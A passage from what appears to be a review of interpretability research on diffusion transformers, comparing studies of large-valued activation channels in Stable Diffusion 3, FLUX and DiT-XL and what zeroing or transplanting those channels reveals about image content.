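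The size of the values in these channels depends strongly on the noise level. In Stable Diffusion 3, *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) found that the values grew steadily as the noise fell but hardly changed across 1,000 prompts. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports similar trends for Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and a transformer called DiT-XL. This is weak support for the idea that channels serve different purposes at different noise levels, because a channel's values can grow without a change in what they represent.

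Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, give large channels a more important role. For each picture and layer, they selected the 12 channels with the largest average values in FLUX.2-klein and grouped the image locations into two clusters using only those channels. The clusters separated the main subject from the background with an mIoU of about 0.5 at the best layer, compared with about 0.2 for the 12 channels with the smallest averages, and random channels scored in between. In five transformers, setting the largest channels to zero ruined the pictures, while zeroing equally many of the smallest had little effect. The zeroing comparison is somewhat uneven, because zeroing a channel already near zero barely changes anything.

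These results may conflict less than they seem to. Gan and colleagues describe one or two extreme channels. Most channels in a group of 12 are probably much closer to normal size, and these could supply the spatial pattern. Turri and colleagues also moved the largest channels from one generation to another with a different prompt, and this pulled the second picture towards the first prompt. So a channel's average value can stay nearly the same across prompts while the group still carries some of the prompts' content.

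Even so, only 12 channels together could separate a subject from its background, and the researchers did not test whether any of them followed a particular object. The few clear neurons in FLUX.1 suggest that the hidden MLP neurons are still the better place to look in a transformer, but a fair test would compare all of a layer's neurons with rotated copies.
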